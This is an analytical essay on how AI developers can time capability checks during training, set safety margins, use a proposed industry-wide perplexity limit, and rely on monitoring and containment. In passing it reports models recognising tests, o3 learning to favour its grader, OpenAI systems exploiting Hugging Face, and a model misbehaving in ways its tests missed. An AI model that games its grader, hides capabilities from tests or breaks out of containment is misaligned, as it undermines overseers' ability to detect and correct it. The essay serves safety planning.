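The ratio also shows that checks based on compute are poorly suited to this kind of warning. A check gives warning only if it falls after the precursor appears and before the capability does. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between two checks on a logarithmic scale of compute, the chance of this is ln 1.19 divided by the natural logarithm of the spacing factor. The chance is 25% with a check at every doubling, 13% at every fourfold increase and 10% at every sixfold increase.

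Responding to an alarm uses up lead time only while training continues. A developer who stops the run as soon as the alarm goes off can investigate for a week without the model learning anything more, although this delays the run. Under OpenAI's August procedure, training could continue for about an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause, which is 120 steps if each takes 30 seconds. An automatic stop would take a step or two, but every false alarm would interrupt the run.

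### Spacing checks without a precursor

If nobody knows what to watch for, the simplest assumption is a memoryless wait, with the same chance h of the change at every step. The chance that it happens between two checks is

$$P = 1 - e^{-h\Delta}$$

If the hazard is 0.1 per 1,000 steps and checks are 1,000 steps apart, the chance of a change in any one interval is 9.5%. The table gives the figures for other spacings, assuming each check is certain to detect the change.

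| Steps between checks | Chance of a change in one interval | Average steps from change to detection | Chance of a change by step 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 50 | 95% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 510 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 2,700 | 95% |

More frequent checks shorten the time that a developer unknowingly trains a model with a new capability, but they don't make the capability less likely to emerge. A developer who wants to prevent it has to change the training recipe or stop training.

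How close the checks should be depends on what that exposure costs. Let c be the cost of one check and d the harm from each step of undetected exposure. When changes are rare, the average cost per step is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\Delta} + \frac{h\,d\,\Delta}{2}$$

and the spacing that minimises it is

$$\Delta^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{h\,d}}$$

If the burden of one check equals the harm from 50 steps of exposure, the best spacing between checks at this hazard is 1,000 steps. If each exposed step does a hundred times as much harm, the best spacing falls to 100 steps. The formula is no use where one exposed step could be catastrophic, because no spacing is close enough. In that case, containment has to be effective before the change.

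The same exposure is usually less dangerous in pre-training than in reinforcement learning. During pre-training, the model predicts existing text and takes no actions, so the main danger is that someone steals the weights. During reinforcement learning with tools, the model acts at every step. OpenAI was therefore right to focus its August pause and its monitoring on reinforcement learning.

Real checks also miss some capability gains. If each check has an independent 50% chance of detecting a gain, the average exposure with 1,000-step spacing rises from about 510 steps to 1,510. But checking more often won't help if every check misses for the same reason, such as the test lacking the right question or the model recognising it as a test.

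### Margins when only a trend is known

Between one model and the next, the forecaster usually has only a trend. The margin then has to cover the expected rise before the next check, the rise while the developer responds, and the error in both the measurement and the forecast. If a score rises at a rate g and the error could be as large as ε, the developer should act at

$$\text{action level} = \text{limit} - g(\Delta + R) - \varepsilon$$

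For a quantity that grows exponentially, such as METR's time horizon, the margin is a factor instead of a difference. Suppose a developer wants better safeguards in place before it trains a model with a horizon above 40 hours, and can respond immediately. Horizons double every 3.6 months, and measured horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

| Time between checks | Growth before the next check | Total margin | Measured horizon at which to act |
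|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 2.8 times | 14 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 4.1 times | 10 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 7.3 times | 5.5 hours |

With monthly checks, most of the margin covers measurement error, so a better estimate of how long people take on the tasks would help more than switching to weekly checks.

This margin protects against ordinary error but not against a change in the trend. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a margin based on the September forecast's 90% interval would barely have covered Claude Fable 5.2, and one based on the older, slower trend would have fallen far short. Developers should therefore recalculate margins after every release, not only at the scheduled review.

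Requiring companies to commit to a forecast would also help. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) proposes that before a frontier training run, companies share the compute and capability level they expect, whether the model will approach any risk threshold, and how they will monitor it. Outsiders could then compare the forecasts with the results and estimate ε from a company's own record.

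### A shared limit on loss

A margin that one company adopts alone does little if a competitor trains past the same level. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes log-perplexity as a common measure for the whole industry. For a base model, which has finished pre-training but not the later stages, log-perplexity is the same as the loss. Developers would commit to not crossing a given limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

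GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, but says "I don't know what those capabilities will be" and adds that developers may not be testing for them yet.

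A company post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI on 30 November went further, calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits would loosen as confidence in safety grows. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The post does not specify the exact threshold or what would count as passing.

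Limits based on loss have two advantages. Developers can forecast loss well, so they would know before a run roughly when it would reach the limit. Loss also reflects gains in efficiency, which a limit on compute misses. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given loss, a compute limit lets developers train to a lower loss, but a loss limit doesn't. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to compute for that reason. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, calls perplexity a natural metric for limits.

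But Pachocki's reasoning depends on the claim that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through better compression, which means better prediction of text. OpenAI's own figures cast doubt on that claim. Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. During those years reasoning models arrived, and Epoch's index began to rise more than twice as fast. A limit on loss would have missed almost all of these changes. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason at length doesn't lower its perplexity. The base model's loss also doesn't change during reinforcement learning, which is when o3 came to favour its grader.

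The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data, and Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this data is computer code. The models could therefore rank differently on other text. Lourie and colleagues similarly found that the loss at which models reached a given score depended on the text used to measure the loss.

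Comparing companies also requires a correction. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose one model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another divides it into 1,250 tokens with an average loss of 0.64. The total loss is 800 for both, so they predict the passage equally well, but only the second has crossed a limit of 0.70. The remedy is to divide the total by a length that doesn't depend on the tokens:

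$$\text{loss per byte} = \frac{\text{number of tokens} \times \text{loss per token}}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is easy and that they had not made a specific proposal. The arithmetic is indeed easy, but any actual agreement would have to specify the adjustment.

Gaming is harder to rule out. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the capabilities that matter. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game than perplexity. An outside body could make gaming harder by testing models on many kinds of secret text, since a model that predicted all of them badly would probably be worse overall.

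Stein-Perlman also objects that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit was in place, so the first run after it was lifted could be a very large step in capability. That is a good reason to lift limits gradually, as Pachocki intends. Stein-Perlman would rather limit compute, but researchers would keep finding better methods under a compute limit too.

A small difference in loss between limits can require much more compute. If loss falls by 0.05 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, the illustrative rate used earlier for scaling forecasts, going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about 3.3 times as much compute. Crossing Pachocki's window, from 0.70 to 0.68, takes about 1.5 times as much. Developers would need to act before reaching the limit, partly because lowering the learning rate at the end of a run usually reduces loss further.

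The forecast behind the limit is weak because it gives a range of loss but not the capabilities to expect, and it extrapolates from very few examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The limit is therefore useful for capping step size, which doesn't require knowing what comes next, but not for warning of a particular danger. It would need to be combined with separate limits on reinforcement learning and on what the finished model can do. Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" is broad enough to include them.

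The milestone needs as much detail as the limit. For example, an agreement could require monitors to catch all 300 planted cases of misbehaviour. This would show with 95% confidence that they miss no more than about 1% of such cases, though real misbehaviour may look different. Pachocki expects later models to be harder to audit and better at recognising tests, so a monitor that passes at one limit would have to pass again at the next.

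### Matching the remedy to the limit

The right remedy depends on why a change might take the developer by surprise.

| Why a change might come as a surprise | Kind of limit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The test gives no credit for partial success | Practical | Partial credit, hints or many attempts |
| The developer checks a known precursor too rarely | Practical | A cheap probe at closely spaced checkpoints |
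| The arrival date varies with the seed | Practical if a precursor exists, otherwise unknown | Plan for the earliest date; train copies from a checkpoint |
| The model recognises the test | Practical, but worsening | Monitor real use; measure recognition at each checkpoint |
| The trend changes | Practical in principle | Wider margins and smaller steps |
| Undetectable differences decide the timing | Intrinsic | Containment, early stops and reversible steps |

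When the limit on prediction is intrinsic, a safety margin has to cover the whole range of steps at which the capability could plausibly appear. If ten runs with different seeds gain a capability between steps 40,000 and 60,000, the developer should have containment in place well before step 40,000, because ten runs are unlikely to include the earliest possible step. An eleventh run has a one-in-eleven chance of gaining the capability earlier than any of the ten.

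Reversible steps limit the damage from a surprise. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after monitoring revealed behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and later restored limited access. OpenAI could do this because it still controlled the model. A developer cannot recall published weights, so publishing them calls for the widest safety margin.

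Going back to an earlier checkpoint may also remove a capability only temporarily. If the starting weights and the recipe largely determine when the capability appears, the resumed run will gain it again at about the same step unless the developer changes something, such as the training data. Reordering the same data would help only if the outcome had depended on chance.

Small steps are the best general protection, partly because they limit how far developers have to extrapolate trends and margins. They can't guarantee small changes, because a threshold like the one Gu and colleagues found for invented biographies can fall within any step, however short. But a small step does guarantee that the new model is otherwise very similar to the previous one, which the developer has already tested, and this makes it easier to find out what changed.

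### What the checks cost

Frequent checks produce false alarms even when each check is accurate. A run of 100,000 steps with a check every 500 steps has 200 checks. If each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the developer should expect two false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 87%. Acting only after two alarms in a row would cut the expected number to about 0.02, but it would use up another 500 steps of lead time. It also would not prevent a false alarm if the error persists across checks, as it did when Howe's models formed the precursor but had no way to learn copying.

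A false alarm is more disruptive when every alarm stops the run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone takes about 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers, and reports that the new security requirements were very costly and delayed its research. A developer under this pressure may ignore alarms or raise their thresholds, which is one more reason to publish the thresholds in advance. Rules that apply to all developers reduce the pressure because competitors face the same delays.

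Under-elicitation, the failure of testers to bring out everything a model can do, by contrast makes a dangerous model look safe. Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no company can draw out a model's full abilities as internet users eventually will, so thresholds have to allow for this. In the time-horizon example, if users could later double the measured horizon with better tools, the action level with monthly checks would fall from 14 hours to 7. Fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task before testing reduces under-elicitation, but makes each check take longer.

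The August decision on Astra handled this trade-off sensibly. "Cannot rule out" is a low bar for tightening controls, so it will sometimes delay a harmless model. That delay ends when better evidence arrives, but missing a dangerous model may cause lasting harm.

### Forecasts or containment

One argument for relying mainly on forecasts is that researchers have overcome many of the limits on prediction, for example with hints and with the precursor for copying. Containment is also expensive and can fail. The August slowdown followed an incident in which OpenAI's systems exploited Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Containment also takes time to build. On 18 August, 11 days after OpenAI tightened its controls, many Astra workloads had yet to move to secure systems. Without forecasts, a developer can't know how strong containment must be or when it must be ready.

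One argument for relying only on containment is that no one has published a tested precursor for a dangerous capability, and Pachocki expects capabilities that developers may not be testing for. Containment avoids both problems if it is strong enough for whatever the model turns out to be able to do.

That condition is itself a forecast, so containment can't replace forecasting entirely. A sandbox that holds today's model may not hold one that is better at finding software flaws. But the two arguments have different weaknesses, and the evidence favours containment as the default during training, at least for models that act through tools. Developers should then use forecasts to decide how strong the containment should be and when to apply it. A rough forecast is enough to justify stricter controls, as with Astra. Looser controls should require a forecasting method that has already predicted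 the capability in question, on runs not used to tune it, with a known rate of missed warnings.
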